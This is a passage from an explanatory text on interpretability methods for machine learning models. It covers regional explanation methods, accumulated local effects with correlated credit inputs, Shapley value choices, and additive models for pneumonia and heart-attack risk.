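Decision trees are unstable, because a small change in the data can change the first cut and then everything below it. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that REPID's measures of interaction strength were stable when they repeated their simulations. That is good evidence for the ranking of the interacting inputs, but weaker evidence for the exact subgroup boundaries.

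The COMPAS cuts also depend on the method used to find them. Running GADGET on SHAP values instead of individual curves removed almost the same share of the disagreement, 87%, but moved the cut on prior crimes from 4.5 to 2.5. That change moves a defendant with three prior crimes from the "few" group to the "many" group. The SVM's predictions probably don't jump at either value, or at age 32, so a defendant near a boundary may fit neither region's curve well. The cuts are therefore weak evidence of thresholds in the model, and even weaker evidence of thresholds in real life.

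The team's simulations show what else can go wrong:

- **Correlated inputs.** One test used a neural network, 1,000 cases and a single correct input to split on. With a correlation of up to 0.7 between the two interacting inputs, GADGET always chose the right one. At 0.9, the version based on individual curves chose the wrong one in 30% of runs, because the sweeps asked the network about combinations it had hardly seen. The version based on accumulated local effects was right every time.
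- **The number of regions.** In another test, the correct answer was five regions. Over 30 runs with a random forest, the version based on individual curves found between 2 and 11, with a median of 5. The version based on accumulated local effects found up to 16.
- **False interactions.** In a third test, x₁ and x₂ interacted, x₃ was nearly a copy of x₂, and x₄ had no effect. GADGET sometimes split on x₃ and even x₄. When PINT chose the inputs first, these splits disappeared.

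PINT accepted a false interaction too often when a correlated input let the model learn a simpler pattern than the true one. It can also exclude a useful input. In the bicycle model, temperature failed the test, but allowing splits on temperature removed another 15% of the disagreement between the curves for hour of the day.

These checks don't cover the choice of model. Another model that predicts the COMPAS ratings equally well could produce different regions, and the team leaves this question to later work. As with the hip-fracture curves in the gambling case, an analyst could refit the model on resampled data, rerun the search each time and count how often each split reappears.

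Small regions make the problem harder to see. A region of 30 people can have a neat curve if their individual curves agree, even if the model learned that part of its behaviour from a few cases. The grey bands on GADGET's plots don't show this because, like the bands in the gambling case, they only show how much the curves differ between people.

### Clustering the curves first

An older method does the steps in the opposite order. Britton (2019), in *VINE*, groups the curves before looking for a rule that describes each group:

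1. Cluster the individual curves by their slopes, without using any other information about the people.
2. For each cluster, fit a decision tree with a single split that separates its members from everyone else. The split becomes the cluster's description, such as "temperature above 20".
3. Merge clusters whose descriptions use the same input in the same direction, with cut points within 5% of the range of one another.

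VINE plots the overall average curve and shows the clusters' curves as exceptions to it. In the loan model, it would find the same two groups as REPID, because one split on employment describes them perfectly.

Britton tested VINE on data about diabetes, house prices and bicycle rentals, measuring how well a reader could reconstruct the model's predictions from the plots. For each case, the measure adds one value from each input's plot to the average prediction and compares the sum with the model's real prediction. On several of the data sets, VINE's plots did better than average curves did. The result is useful, though one would expect plots with more curves to do somewhat better.

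The main difficulty is in the second step. The clustering uses only the similarity of the curves, so a cluster may have no simple description. One person may also match the descriptions of two clusters, or of none. Herbinger and colleagues ran VINE on their simulation with four different slopes. With two clusters, it separated the cases sensibly by x₃. With five clusters, VINE merged them into three, two of which still mixed curves of clearly different shapes. This is unsurprising, because each of the four slopes depends on x₁ and x₃ together, and a single split can't describe a combination of two conditions.

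REPID forms only groups that a rule can describe, so its regions never overlap and always have a definition. But it can miss a natural cluster that no short series of cuts would isolate.

### Regions where explanations agree

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different problem, which is that explanation methods often contradict each other. It shows that this happens because methods differ in how much of each interaction they include and in how they handle correlated inputs. GRANITE looks for regions where two chosen methods give nearly the same answer.

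The loan model shows why this works. For self-employed applicants, predicted risk rose per unit of debt by 0.50 on their own curves, 0.40 on the SHAP plot and 0.30 on the average curve. If the analyst splits the applicants by employment and recalculates everything within each group, all three slopes are 0.50 for the self-employed and 0.10 for the salaried. REPID is a special case of GRANITE in which the two methods are individual curves and average curves.

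The team tested GRANITE on the bicycle data with three types of model: boosted trees, a neural network and a random forest. They found the regions on training data and measured the remaining disagreement on test data, which is a fairer test than the one behind the 86% for COMPAS. The ranges cover the averages for the three models:

| Explanations compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
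|---|---|---|---|
| Individual and average curves | 26–30% | 10–12% | 3–4% |
| Importance scores with and without interactions | 36–42% | 12–16% | 3–6% |
| Average curves that ignore or respect correlations | 36–37% | 15–18% | 11–16% |

Four regions were enough to remove most of the disagreement in every row. However, bicycle rentals suit the method well because people ride at very different times on working days than on other days, and one cut separates the two kinds of day. As in the surgery case, agreement between explanations doesn't show that the model is right.

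Interactions that change smoothly need more regions. Suppose the slope of debt in the loan model ranged evenly from 0.10 to 0.50 depending on the applicant's years in business, instead of jumping between two values. Two equal regions would leave 25% of the disagreement, four would leave 6% and eight would leave just under 2%. If a second, independent input affected the slope just as strongly, getting down to 6% would take 16 regions. A third such input would raise that to 64, and 64 curves are hardly easier to read than the individual curves they replace.

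GRANITE can reduce this problem by keeping interactions between pairs of inputs and removing only those among three or more. In one simulation, x₁ interacted smoothly with x₂ when x₃ was positive and with x₄ when x₃ was negative. A single cut at x₃ = 0 was enough, and a two-input surface in each region showed the remaining interaction. The analyst has to read surfaces as well as curves, but far fewer plots in total.

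Computation also limits GRANITE, which combines every person's value of an input with every other person's remaining inputs. For 1,000 people, this takes a million predictions per input. The team used samples of that size, which gave reasonable regions for bicycle rentals but might contain very few people from a small minority.

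## Credit default: curves when inputs are correlated

Banks use risk models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default, and the inputs to these models are often strongly correlated. A mortgage record, for example, may include the original amount, the amount still owed, the original term and the remaining term, and each of these predicts the others well. Credit data are therefore a clear example of how correlated inputs affect a model's prediction curve.

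### A neural network for Spanish mortgages

*Unwrapping Black-Box Models* (Tejero, 2022) tested popular explanation methods on a realistic credit model. Tejero works in banking supervision at the Banco de España, Spain's central bank, and used data from its credit register on 3,184,956 mortgages as of January 2018. The model had to predict which mortgages would be in default a year later, and 0.61% of them were.

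The model is a neural network with 19 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 units each and 24,577 parameters. Its AUC on a validation sample was 0.90. Defaults are rare, so Tejero gave them extra weight in training. As a result, the heights of the curves aren't real default rates, a problem the gambling curves also had.

Tejero drew individual curves, average curves and accumulated local effects. As a check, Tejero added a simpler plot, called a mean-prediction plot. To make it, Tejero sorted the mortgages by one input without altering any records, divided them into buckets of equal size, and plotted the mean prediction in each bucket next to the actual default rate.

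All these plots showed a similar pattern for the borrower's age. Tejero takes the match between the average and accumulated curves as a sign that unrealistic records haven't distorted the average. This is a fair inference because accumulated local effects make little use of such records. The individual curves followed the average for only some borrowers.

The curves for the loan's original and remaining amounts were harder to interpret. The average and accumulated curves again agreed, and suggested that both inputs had only a small influence. But the mean prediction and the default rate both changed direction as the amounts grew, while the other two curves did not. Tejero suspected the strong dependence between the two amounts and drew a two-input surface for them, but it gave no further insight. The paper concludes that it isn't clear what such a mismatch means or how to find its cause.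 The loan model below suggests an answer.

Gender produced another mismatch. In the average plot, the category "Other" pushed the prediction in the opposite direction from the mean prediction for people in that category. "Other" includes borrowers whose gender is missing, which is the case for 354,172 mortgages. Age is missing for 15,203 mortgages, all of which also lack gender. A sweep that sets gender to "Other" for everyone changes nothing else in each record, whereas real borrowers without a recorded gender often have other missing values.

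Tejero also compared SHAP with LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the original model's predictions for randomly altered copies of the record. LIME's explanations changed with its settings, such as the number of inputs to include. The SHAP values varied noticeably from run to run because the software estimates them by random sampling. Loan status ranked second in importance under LIME and two measures of predictive power, but near the bottom under SHAP. Tejero partly blames the data, which have strongly dependent inputs, many categories and missing values. Most credit data share these traits, so other lenders should expect similar problems.

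### Borrowers who cannot exist

Suppose a model's inputs include income, total debt and the ratio of debt to income. A borrower earns 40,000 euros and owes 8,000, a ratio of 0.2. A sweep sets the ratio to 0.9 and leaves the other two inputs unchanged, so the altered record describes someone who owes both 20% and 90% of the same income. Tejero gives a similar example: changing only a mortgage's remaining term can make that term longer than the original one. A sweep can also produce combinations that are possible but so rare that the data contain no examples.

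Davis, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk*, counted impossible records in a related setting. They used data from the credit-scoring company FICO on 10,459 borrowers with home equity lines of credit, which let people borrow against the value of their house. With help from FICO staff, they listed 12 rules that genuine records should obey. Six limit single values, such as a rule that a percentage can't exceed 100. The other six compare two inputs, such as a rule that a borrower can't have more credit lines in good standing than credit lines in total.

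The team then generated 5,000 artificial borrowers of the kind that LIME uses. The average borrower broke 2.63 of the 12 rules when they drew each input independently, and this fell only to 1.95 when they drew the inputs jointly to preserve the real correlations.

These borrowers didn't come from sweeps. A sweep breaks fewer rules because it changes only one input and stays within the observed range, so it can't break the limits on single values. It can still break the six rules that compare two inputs. The borrowers here broke an average of 1.33 of those six rules with independent draws and 0.74 with joint draws. Even with joint draws, 1,915 of the 5,000 borrowers had more credit lines in good standing than total credit lines.

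A model will still return a prediction for such a borrower, but training never checks that prediction against an outcome. Training reduces the model's errors on the borrowers in the training data, and a combination of inputs that never occurs there adds nothing to the total error, whatever the model predicts for it. The prediction therefore depends on the type of model and the details of the fitting. A high AUC doesn't show that the prediction is accurate, because the test data also consists of real borrowers and is unlikely to include such combinations.

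Apley simulated how badly this can distort an average curve. Two inputs lay close to a diagonal line, so each nearly determined the other, and the outcome was x₁ + x₂² plus noise. Apley generated 50 data sets of 200 cases and fitted a neural network to each. The networks explained around 97% of the variance in the outcome, about as much as any model could. On many data sets, the average curves were still too inaccurate to be of much use, while the accumulated curves stayed close to the true effects every time.

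The cause of the error is easy to see in a version that uses a decision tree. The data contained no cases with a low x₁ and a high x₂, and the tree's predictions for such cases were much too high. The average curve for x₁ includes those predictions, so it was also too high at low values of x₁.

### Impact Range Assessment and the house with 142 rooms

You, Tulpan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact Range Assessment (IRA)*, turn the sweep into a single number for each input:

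1. Choose an input and take M evenly spaced values from its minimum to its maximum in the data.
2. Draw K records at random.
3. Sweep the input over the M values for each record and note the highest and lowest predictions.
4. Average the K differences.

As a formula,

IRA = (1/K) · sum over the K records of (highest prediction − lowest prediction)

For one record, this is the numerator of Främling's contextual importance. In the toy loan model, the score for debt is (0.10 + 0.50)/2 = 0.30. The result has the same units as the prediction, which makes it easy to explain to people who don't build models.

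One of the team's tests used the median house values of 20,640 Californian districts in the 1990 census. They fitted five types of model, and the score for the average number of rooms per home varied enormously:

| Model | Average swing for rooms (dollars) |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 44,000 |
| Boosted trees | 131,000 |
| Support vector machine | 163,000 |
| Linear (ridge) regression | 1,513,000 |
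| Neural network | 3,448,000 |

The neural network's average swing is almost seven times the highest house value in the data, 500,000 dollars. The swing is so large because the input has a wide range. The median district has 5.2 rooms per home, but the maximum is 141.9, which is 55 standard deviations above the mean. The sweep gives every sampled district up to 142 rooms per home while leaving bedrooms per home unchanged, typically at about one.

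The models differ because each type extrapolates differently. The linear regression changes its prediction by about 10,700 dollars per room, which adds up to about 1.5 million dollars over the sweep's 141-room range. A random forest's prediction is an average of house values in the training data, so it always stays within their range. This makes the forest's score look more sensible, but neither model can reliably predict the value of a district of 142-room homes.

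The 95% interval for the neural network's score is narrow, from 3,432,000 to 3,463,000 dollars, but it covers only uncertainty from the choice of districts to sweep. It doesn't account for unrealistic inputs. You et al. warn that extreme values and unrealistic combinations can inflate the score, and they suggest restricting the sweep to the middle half of the data when this is a concern. That would remove the 142-room homes but not impossible combinations of ordinary values, such as a 20-year mortgage with 25 years left to run.

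### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects avoid most of this extrapolation by moving each person only a short way. Apley and Jingyu Zhu published the journal version of the method in 2020. It has five steps:

1. Cut the range of the input into K intervals, usually with the same number of people in each. Call the edges z₀, z₁, …, z_K.
2. For each person in interval k, run the model twice, with the input at the interval's upper edge and then at its lower edge. Leave the other inputs alone and subtract the second prediction from the first.
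3. Average these differences over the people in the interval.
4. To find the height of the curve at x, add up the averages for all intervals up to the one that contains x.
5. Subtract a constant, so that the curve has a mean of zero over the people in the data.

With nₖ people in interval k, and f(z, cᵢ) for the prediction when person i's input is set to z, the formula is

ALE(x) = Σₖ { (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ [ f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ) ] } − constant

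The outer sum runs over the intervals up to x, and the inner sum over the people in each interval.

The subtraction in step 2 removes whatever the other inputs contribute on their own. In Apley's simulation, the true formula is x₁ + x₂², so the difference for one case is

(zₖ + x₂²) − (zₖ₋₁ + x₂²) = zₖ − zₖ₋₁

The x₂² term cancels, and the differences add up to a straight line with slope 1, which is the correct effect of x₁ no matter how strongly x₁ and x₂ are correlated.

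The method is also fast, because it takes only two predictions per person, no matter how many intervals there are. Apley fitted boosted trees to 1994 census records of 30,162 Americans to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars. Each accumulated curve took about 9 seconds with 500 intervals, and each average curve took about 9 minutes with 100 grid values. The two kinds of curve were nearly identical, so correlations in a real data set don't always distort an average curve. Computing both is a quick way to check whether they have.

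### The loan model with correlated inputs

So far, the toy loan example has had equal numbers of salaried and self-employed applicants at every debt ratio. Now suppose all the salaried applicants have ratios below 0.5 and all the self-employed have ratios above it. The model still predicts a risk of 0.10 + 0.10x for the salaried and 0.10 + 0.50x for the self-employed. In the table, the accumulated curve starts at 0.10 to make it easier to compare with the others.

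| Debt ratio x | Average curve | Accumulated local effects | Mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.25 | 0.175 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Just below 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Just above 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 0.350 |
| 0.75 | 0.325 | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.600 |

The average curve still rises by 0.30 in a straight line, because the sweep gives every applicant every debt ratio. But half of the predictions the curve averages are now for applicants who don't exist, such as salaried people with a debt ratio of 0.9.

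The accumulated curve uses only salaried applicants below 0.5 and only self-employed applicants above it, so it rises by 0.05 in the lower half and 0.25 in the upper half. The total is 0.30 again, but only because the groups are the same size and split exactly at the middle of the range.

The mean prediction rises by 0.50. This includes the same 0.05 and 0.25, plus a jump of 0.20 at a debt ratio of 0.5, where the applicants change from salaried to self-employed. The change in job type causes the jump, so no applicant's predicted risk would jump if only their debt ratio moved from 0.49 to 0.51. Tejero points out that a mean-prediction plot can even slope steeply for an input that the model doesn't use.

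Correlation between inputs probably explains the mortgage curves for loan size, where the average and accumulated curves agree but the mean prediction differs. If an input's contribution to a model is additive, the average and accumulated curves both recover it, even when the input is correlated with others. The mean prediction also includes the effects of everything that varies with the input. This pattern suggests that people with large and small loans also differ in other ways that matter to the model. Tejero's two-input surface wouldn't reveal this if the important differences were in the other 17 inputs, but comparing those inputs from bucket to bucket might.

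### How many intervals to use

Fritz emphasises in *ALE Intervals, Piece-Wise Constant Models and Categorical Features* that the result depends on where the intervals begin and end. The accumulated curve is a straight line within each interval, so if a random forest's prediction jumps inside a wide interval, the plot shows a gradual slope.

Wide intervals also bring back the extrapolation. With a single interval from 0 to 1, step 2 moves every loan applicant across the whole range, and the result is the average curve. With three equal intervals, the middle one contains both kinds of applicant, and step 2 moves some of each kind past 0.5.

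| Equal intervals | Rise from 0 to 0.5 | Rise from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.217 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.230 |
| Any even number | 0.050 | 0.250 |

An even number of intervals gives the exact answer because an edge then falls at 0.5. In real data, nobody knows where such an edge should be, which is a reason to use many narrow intervals.

Their drawback is noise. Each average in step 3 comes only from the people in one interval, and step 4 adds up the errors. Heiß and colleagues show that this part of the variance grows roughly in proportion to K/n, where n is the number of people. In one of their simulations with overfitted boosted trees, they computed curves on about 100 intervals, using either 1,250 training cases or 250 held-out cases. The held-out cases left only two or three per interval. The variance of the accumulated curve for one input was 0.10 with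 the larger sample and 0.60 with the smaller. The variance of the average curve barely changed, at 0.23 and 0.24.

In the simulation from the gambling case, which has two closely correlated inputs, the accumulated curve did far better when there was enough data. With 10,000 cases and well-tuned trees, the average curve for one of these inputs had a typical bias of 0.41, compared with 0.05 for the accumulated curve. A bank with three million mortgages can use hundreds of intervals, so the choice matters most for small lenders and rare kinds of loan.

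### Inputs that both correlate and interact

Heiß and colleagues measured each curve's bias against its own exact version, computed from the true formula, x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂. The exact versions differ for x₁, where the average curve is a straight line and the accumulated curve is a parabola. The simulation therefore shows that the accumulated curve is easier to estimate when inputs are correlated, but it can't show that it is the right curve to use.

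Apley discusses a simpler case, f = x₁x₂, where both inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. The average curve for x₁ is flat at 0, because x₂ is as often negative as positive. For the accumulated curve, the local effect of x₁ is x₂, and people with x₁ = z have an average x₂ of ρz. Adding up these effects gives

ALE(z) = ρ(z² − 1)/2

(The 2016 version of the paper omits the ½.) This curve is U-shaped, which correctly conveys that raising x₁ tends to raise the prediction for people with a high x₁ and lower it for people with a low one. But each person's individual curve, with x₂ held fixed, is a straight line. Apley thinks a case can be made for either curve and calls the debate largely academic, since nobody should interpret a single-input curve on its own when there is a strong interaction.

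The loan model has the same difficulty. The accumulated curve bends at a ratio of 0.5, which a credit officer could easily mistake for a threshold above which debt becomes dangerous. The bend appears because the curve averages over different applicants at different ratios, and no applicant's own curve has one.

An accumulated curve is therefore unreliable for large changes. If a self-employed applicant cut their debt ratio from 1 to 0, the prediction would fall by 0.50, but the accumulated curve falls by only 0.30 because its lower half describes salaried people. In this example, the curve is correct for small changes near the applicant's present ratio. If both kinds of applicant were common at that ratio, it would be wrong even for small changes, because it would average their slopes as an average curve does.

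One remedy is to draw regional curves, here split by employment, and to end each curve where its group's data ends. Another is a two-input version of accumulated local effects, which shows only the interaction. Apley used census data to look at the effect of raising working hours from 35 to 80 a week. For 75-year-olds, this raises the predicted log-odds of a high income by about 0.6, but the interaction surface alone falls by 0.5 because it leaves out the separate curve for hours. Apley uses black rectangles to mark cells of the surface that contain nobody, such as unusual combinations of age and hours.

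Inputs without a natural order, such as province or loan purpose, are also a problem. Wright and colleagues explain that the method requires an order to determine which category comes next. Tejero therefore drew no accumulated plot for gender. Many fields in a mortgage record are categories of this kind, so an analyst can't simply replace every average curve with an accumulated one.

### True to the model or true to the data

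Suppose a second lender's model ignores job type and predicts 0.10 + 0.10x for debt ratios up to 0.5 and 0.10 + 0.50x for higher ones. Both models make the same prediction for every applicant in the data, because no salaried applicant has a ratio above 0.5 and no self-employed applicant has one below it. Their mean-prediction plots are therefore identical. But the second model's average curve rises by 0.50, including the jump at 0.5, while the original's rises by 0.30.

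Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should distinguish two such models. The disagreement began with Shapley values, which require a rule for filling in the inputs that haven't been revealed. The interventional rule fills them in with values from the whole population, as an average curve does. The observational rule uses values typical of people who share the revealed inputs, as a mean-prediction plot does. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that both rules are legitimate and that the choice depends on the purpose.

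Chen and colleagues use a refused loan to argue for staying true to the model. The applicant wants to know what to change to get a different answer from this lender, so the refusal should be attributed only to inputs that the model uses. Chen and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to data from the online lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their population averages in that order. Predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking used interventional Shapley values.

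This result is close to guaranteed. In a linear model, the interventional Shapley value of input i is

βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is its coefficient and μᵢ its average. This is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that input is set to its average, so the ranking could hardly lose. It illustrates the argument well, but the argument itself has to carry the weight. And it is a strong argument, because the two toy lenders really would treat some future applicants differently. A salaried person with a debt ratio of 0.7 would get a predicted risk of 0.17 from the original model and 0.45 from the one that ignores job type.

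The case for staying true to the data comes from biology. Someone looking for the genes behind a drug's effect doesn't care which of several correlated genes a model happened to pick. Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, chose 40 of the genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that uses few inputs and tends to keep only some of each group of correlated ones. The observational values recovered more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to genes correlated with the ones in the model.

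However, the interventional values also improved when the team switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated inputs. This somewhat weakens the case for observational values, because a researcher who wants to learn about the world can choose such a model and still explain it faithfully.

Observational values can credit an input the model never uses. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths among 25,535 Americans from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, and body mass index still received credit because it is correlated with those inputs. This can help expose a model that relies on a protected trait through correlated inputs. A model can be unfair in this way even if its average curve looks harmless.

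*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between interventional and observational values as a source of controversy, and computes both for comparison. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests that interventional values suit models with few inputs and observational values suit data with strong correlations. The gene experiment doesn't fit this rule well, because the lasso used few inputs and the observational values still did better. Choosing by purpose, as Chen and colleagues propose, works better than this rule.

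If a model doesn't use an input, all the differences in step 2 are zero and the accumulated local effects curve is flat, which is true to the model. The method also keeps its inputs close to those of real people, which is true to the data. For a lender who wants to know how a model treats its current applicants, this is usually the best of the three curves. A lender who expects a new kind of applicant, such as salaried people with high debts, needs to know what the model would predict for them before they start applying. A sweep is useful here because it extrapolates beyond the data.

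### Reasons for a refusal and validation of a model

Lenders must give reasons to the people they refuse and satisfy supervisors that they understand the model as a whole. According to Davis and colleagues, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires lenders to be able to disclose up to four key factors that lowered a rejected consumer's credit score. Tejero cites several European rules that call for an understanding of the whole model, including the Capital Requirements Regulation and the European Banking Authority's guidelines on granting and monitoring loans. Davis and colleagues wrote in 2023 and Tejero in 2022, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, so their summaries aren't a reliable guide to the rules in force today.

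An average or accumulated curve can't explain a single refusal, because it is the same for every applicant. Listing the factors in a refusal letter requires an attribution, preferably an interventional one, because the letter should include only inputs that the model used.

The applicant's individual curve is more practical because it shows how far the debt would have to fall, provided the other inputs could stay the same. Often they couldn't, because paying off a loan changes the total debt, the number of open accounts and the ratio together. Davis and colleagues instead searched for sets of changes that would reverse the model's decision, using rules to limit the search to changes that are possible. They found suggestions for 99% of the people in their test data.

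Average and accumulated curves are much more useful for validating the whole model. A validator can use them to check whether predicted risk rises with debt and falls with income, and whether it behaves unexpectedly at the ends of the range. The mean-prediction plot belongs in the same file, as long as nobody mistakes it for the effect of the input. It shows for which borrowers the model underestimates default risk, which the other two curves can't show, provided that actual default rates are plotted alongside the predictions on the same scale.

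## Pneumonia deaths: a model made of its own curves

All the methods so far draw curves to show how a finished model behaves. The alternative is to build the model out of curves, one per input, and add up their values for a given patient. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) built a model like this to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Some of its curves described the data accurately but could have led to deaths if a hospital had acted on them.

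The data came from a mid-1990s project to predict patients' risk of dying from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate method, which learned simple rules, had found that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, although doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor. The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If hospitals used a model with this pattern to send asthmatics home, those patients would lose the care that had lowered their risk.

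The researchers could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they chose logistic regression because nobody could tell what other patterns of this kind the network had learned.

### Single-input and pairwise terms

A generalized additive model has the form

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

where β₀ is a constant, p is the number of inputs, and each f is a curve, often called a shape function. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Each curve has a mean of zero over the training patients, so values above zero raise the predicted risk and values below zero lower it.

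As in any additive model, every patient's curve has the same shape in log-odds, so a single plot shows how the input affects the prediction for all patients. But a curve can extend over input values for which there is no data.

The model has no interactions in log-odds, which may cost accuracy. Caruana and colleagues therefore added terms for selected pairs of inputs:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

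Each pairwise term is a surface, which they drew as a heat map. They call this version GA2M. Fitting it takes four steps:

1. Start with flat curves. Fit a shallow decision tree to the model's current errors using only one input, add a little of the result to that input's curve, and go through the inputs many times. This is gradient boosting with one input per tree, so the result stays additive.
2. Do this on many random resamples of the patients and average the curves. The spread across resamples gives each curve its error bars.
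3. Rank all possible pairs by how much of the remaining error they could explain.
4. Add the best k pairs, with k chosen by cross-validation.

The pneumonia data cover 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. Caruana and colleagues fitted the model to 9,847 patients with 100 resamples and tested it on the other 4,352. The 46 inputs form 46 × 45 / 2 = 1,035 possible pairs, and the model uses 10 of them, which makes 56 plots in total. The team also fitted a much larger model, with 3,956 inputs, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. The AUCs were:

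| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The readable models were about as accurate as the best unreadable ones. Their first place on the pneumonia data is less certain, because the AUCs span only 0.014 from best to worst and each has a standard error of about 0.01, given roughly 470 deaths among the test patients.

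Some of GA2M's advantage over logistic regression came from the detail in its curves. For logistic regression, doctors had divided each continuous input into ranges, such as ages 64–68 and 69–72. When Caruana and colleagues gave GA2M the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

### One patient's risk

To predict a patient's risk, the model adds the values from all the curves to the constant and converts the sum into a probability:

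risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

Caruana and colleagues use a baseline of about −2.20, which corresponds to a risk of 10%. Their age curve is at −0.27 for patients under 50 and at +0.35 for those aged 86. A fever above 41.5 °C adds about 1. For two patients with such a fever and average values on everything else, the calculation is:

| | Under 50 | Aged 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age | −0.27 | +0.35 |
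| Fever | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Sum | −1.47 | −0.85 |
| Predicted risk | 0.19 | 0.30 |

These sums are exact, but they can be long. The readmission model has 4,456 terms. It gave one patient a 93% chance of returning, and the largest term was for 40 previous hospital visits. The patient's six largest terms add up to 1.49, but the terms must total about 4.95 to raise the prediction from the average readmission rate of 8.9% to 93%. The other 70% of that increase is spread over the remaining terms, which few doctors would have time to read.

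### What the pneumonia curves showed

GA2M had also learned the asthma pattern, and this time it was visible on a plot. The plots also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, two similar patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, since these patients may get care earlier and more aggressively. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk (Caruana, 2017), reports the same pattern for heart disease. These findings support the project's decision not to use the neural network, which had probably learned all of these patterns.

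The heart rate curve exposed a quirk in the records. Predicted risk was high for rates of 10–30 and 125–200 and didn't vary between 40 and 120, where no patient had a recorded rate. The records gave 91% of patients a heart rate of 0, apparently because staff entered 0 for any normal or unmeasured value. If another hospital entered a healthy rate of 80, the model would score that patient using a part of the curve that isn't based on any data.

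Most patients also had a 0 for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, and this lowered their predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look well. In both cases the model learned from what the staff did as well as from the patients' condition.

The age curve is flat up to 50, rises slowly to 66 and then quickly to about 90, with small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues speculate that retirement at around 65 may have changed people's activity, insurance and willingness to see a doctor early, and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently. The error bars are fairly tight around 67 but wider from 86 upwards, so the second jump may be an artefact. The team recommends refitting the model on other samples to see whether it persists. They think a dip above age 100 is probably overfitting, because the data contain very few people that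 old. A smoother additive model built from splines shows neither jump but was less accurate.

Cancer raises the predicted risk overall, but the heat map for age and cancer shows that the effect depends on age, which a single curve for cancer couldn't show. Among patients with cancer, predicted risk is highest for the youngest and declines with age, whereas it rises with age among other patients. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to the difference between childhood and adult cancers.

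### Removing and redrawing a curve

Because the model is a sum, an analyst can change one term without changing the others. To remove a term, the analyst sets its curve to zero everywhere, which leaves the average log-odds the same because the curve already had a mean of zero. The analyst can also redraw a term by replacing its values by hand, for example by giving asthma a positive score.

Redrawing the asthma term requires knowing how many asthmatics would have died if treated at home, which the records don't show because most of them received aggressive care. Removing the term avoids having to choose a number, but the model then predicts the same risk for an asthmatic as for an otherwise identical patient without asthma. If the doctors are right about asthma, that prediction is still too low.

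A bigger problem is that other inputs may carry the same pattern. Suppose that intensive care lowers asthmatics' log-odds by 1, and that most asthmatics wheeze when they arrive but few other patients do. The fitted model might split the effect between asthma and wheezing. For a wheezing asthmatic with a baseline of −2.20, the predictions would be:

| | Asthma term | Wheezing term | Predicted risk |
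|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.04 |
| Asthma term removed | 0 | −0.4 | 0.07 |
| Asthma deleted from the data, model refitted | none | about −0.9 | 0.04 |
| Both terms removed | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

Removing the asthma term fixes only part of the error. Deleting asthma from the data and refitting is worse, because the model then attributes most of the effect to wheezing and there is no longer an asthma curve in which someone could notice the error. Caruana similarly argues for keeping such inputs and editing their curves. That is good advice, but whoever edits the model still has to find every curve that carries the pattern.

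Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, measured how much of a gap between the sexes remained after they edited a model to reduce it. They fitted an additive model with pairwise terms to a telephone survey of 442,067 Americans to identify people who had ever had a heart attack. At a single threshold, the model identified 75% of the women who had had a heart attack and 89% of the men. The gap averaged 12.8 percentage points over five random splits of the data. Setting the sex curve and every pairwise term involving sex to zero reduced the gap only to 4.3 points, because other inputs carried much of the pattern. The edit also raised the number of false alarms.

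Combining the edit with a separate constant for each sex cut the gap to 1.0 point. Setting different thresholds for men and women did about as well, at 1.3 points, and didn't require an additive model. Similar results are expected because adding a constant to one group's log-odds has the same effect as moving that group's threshold.

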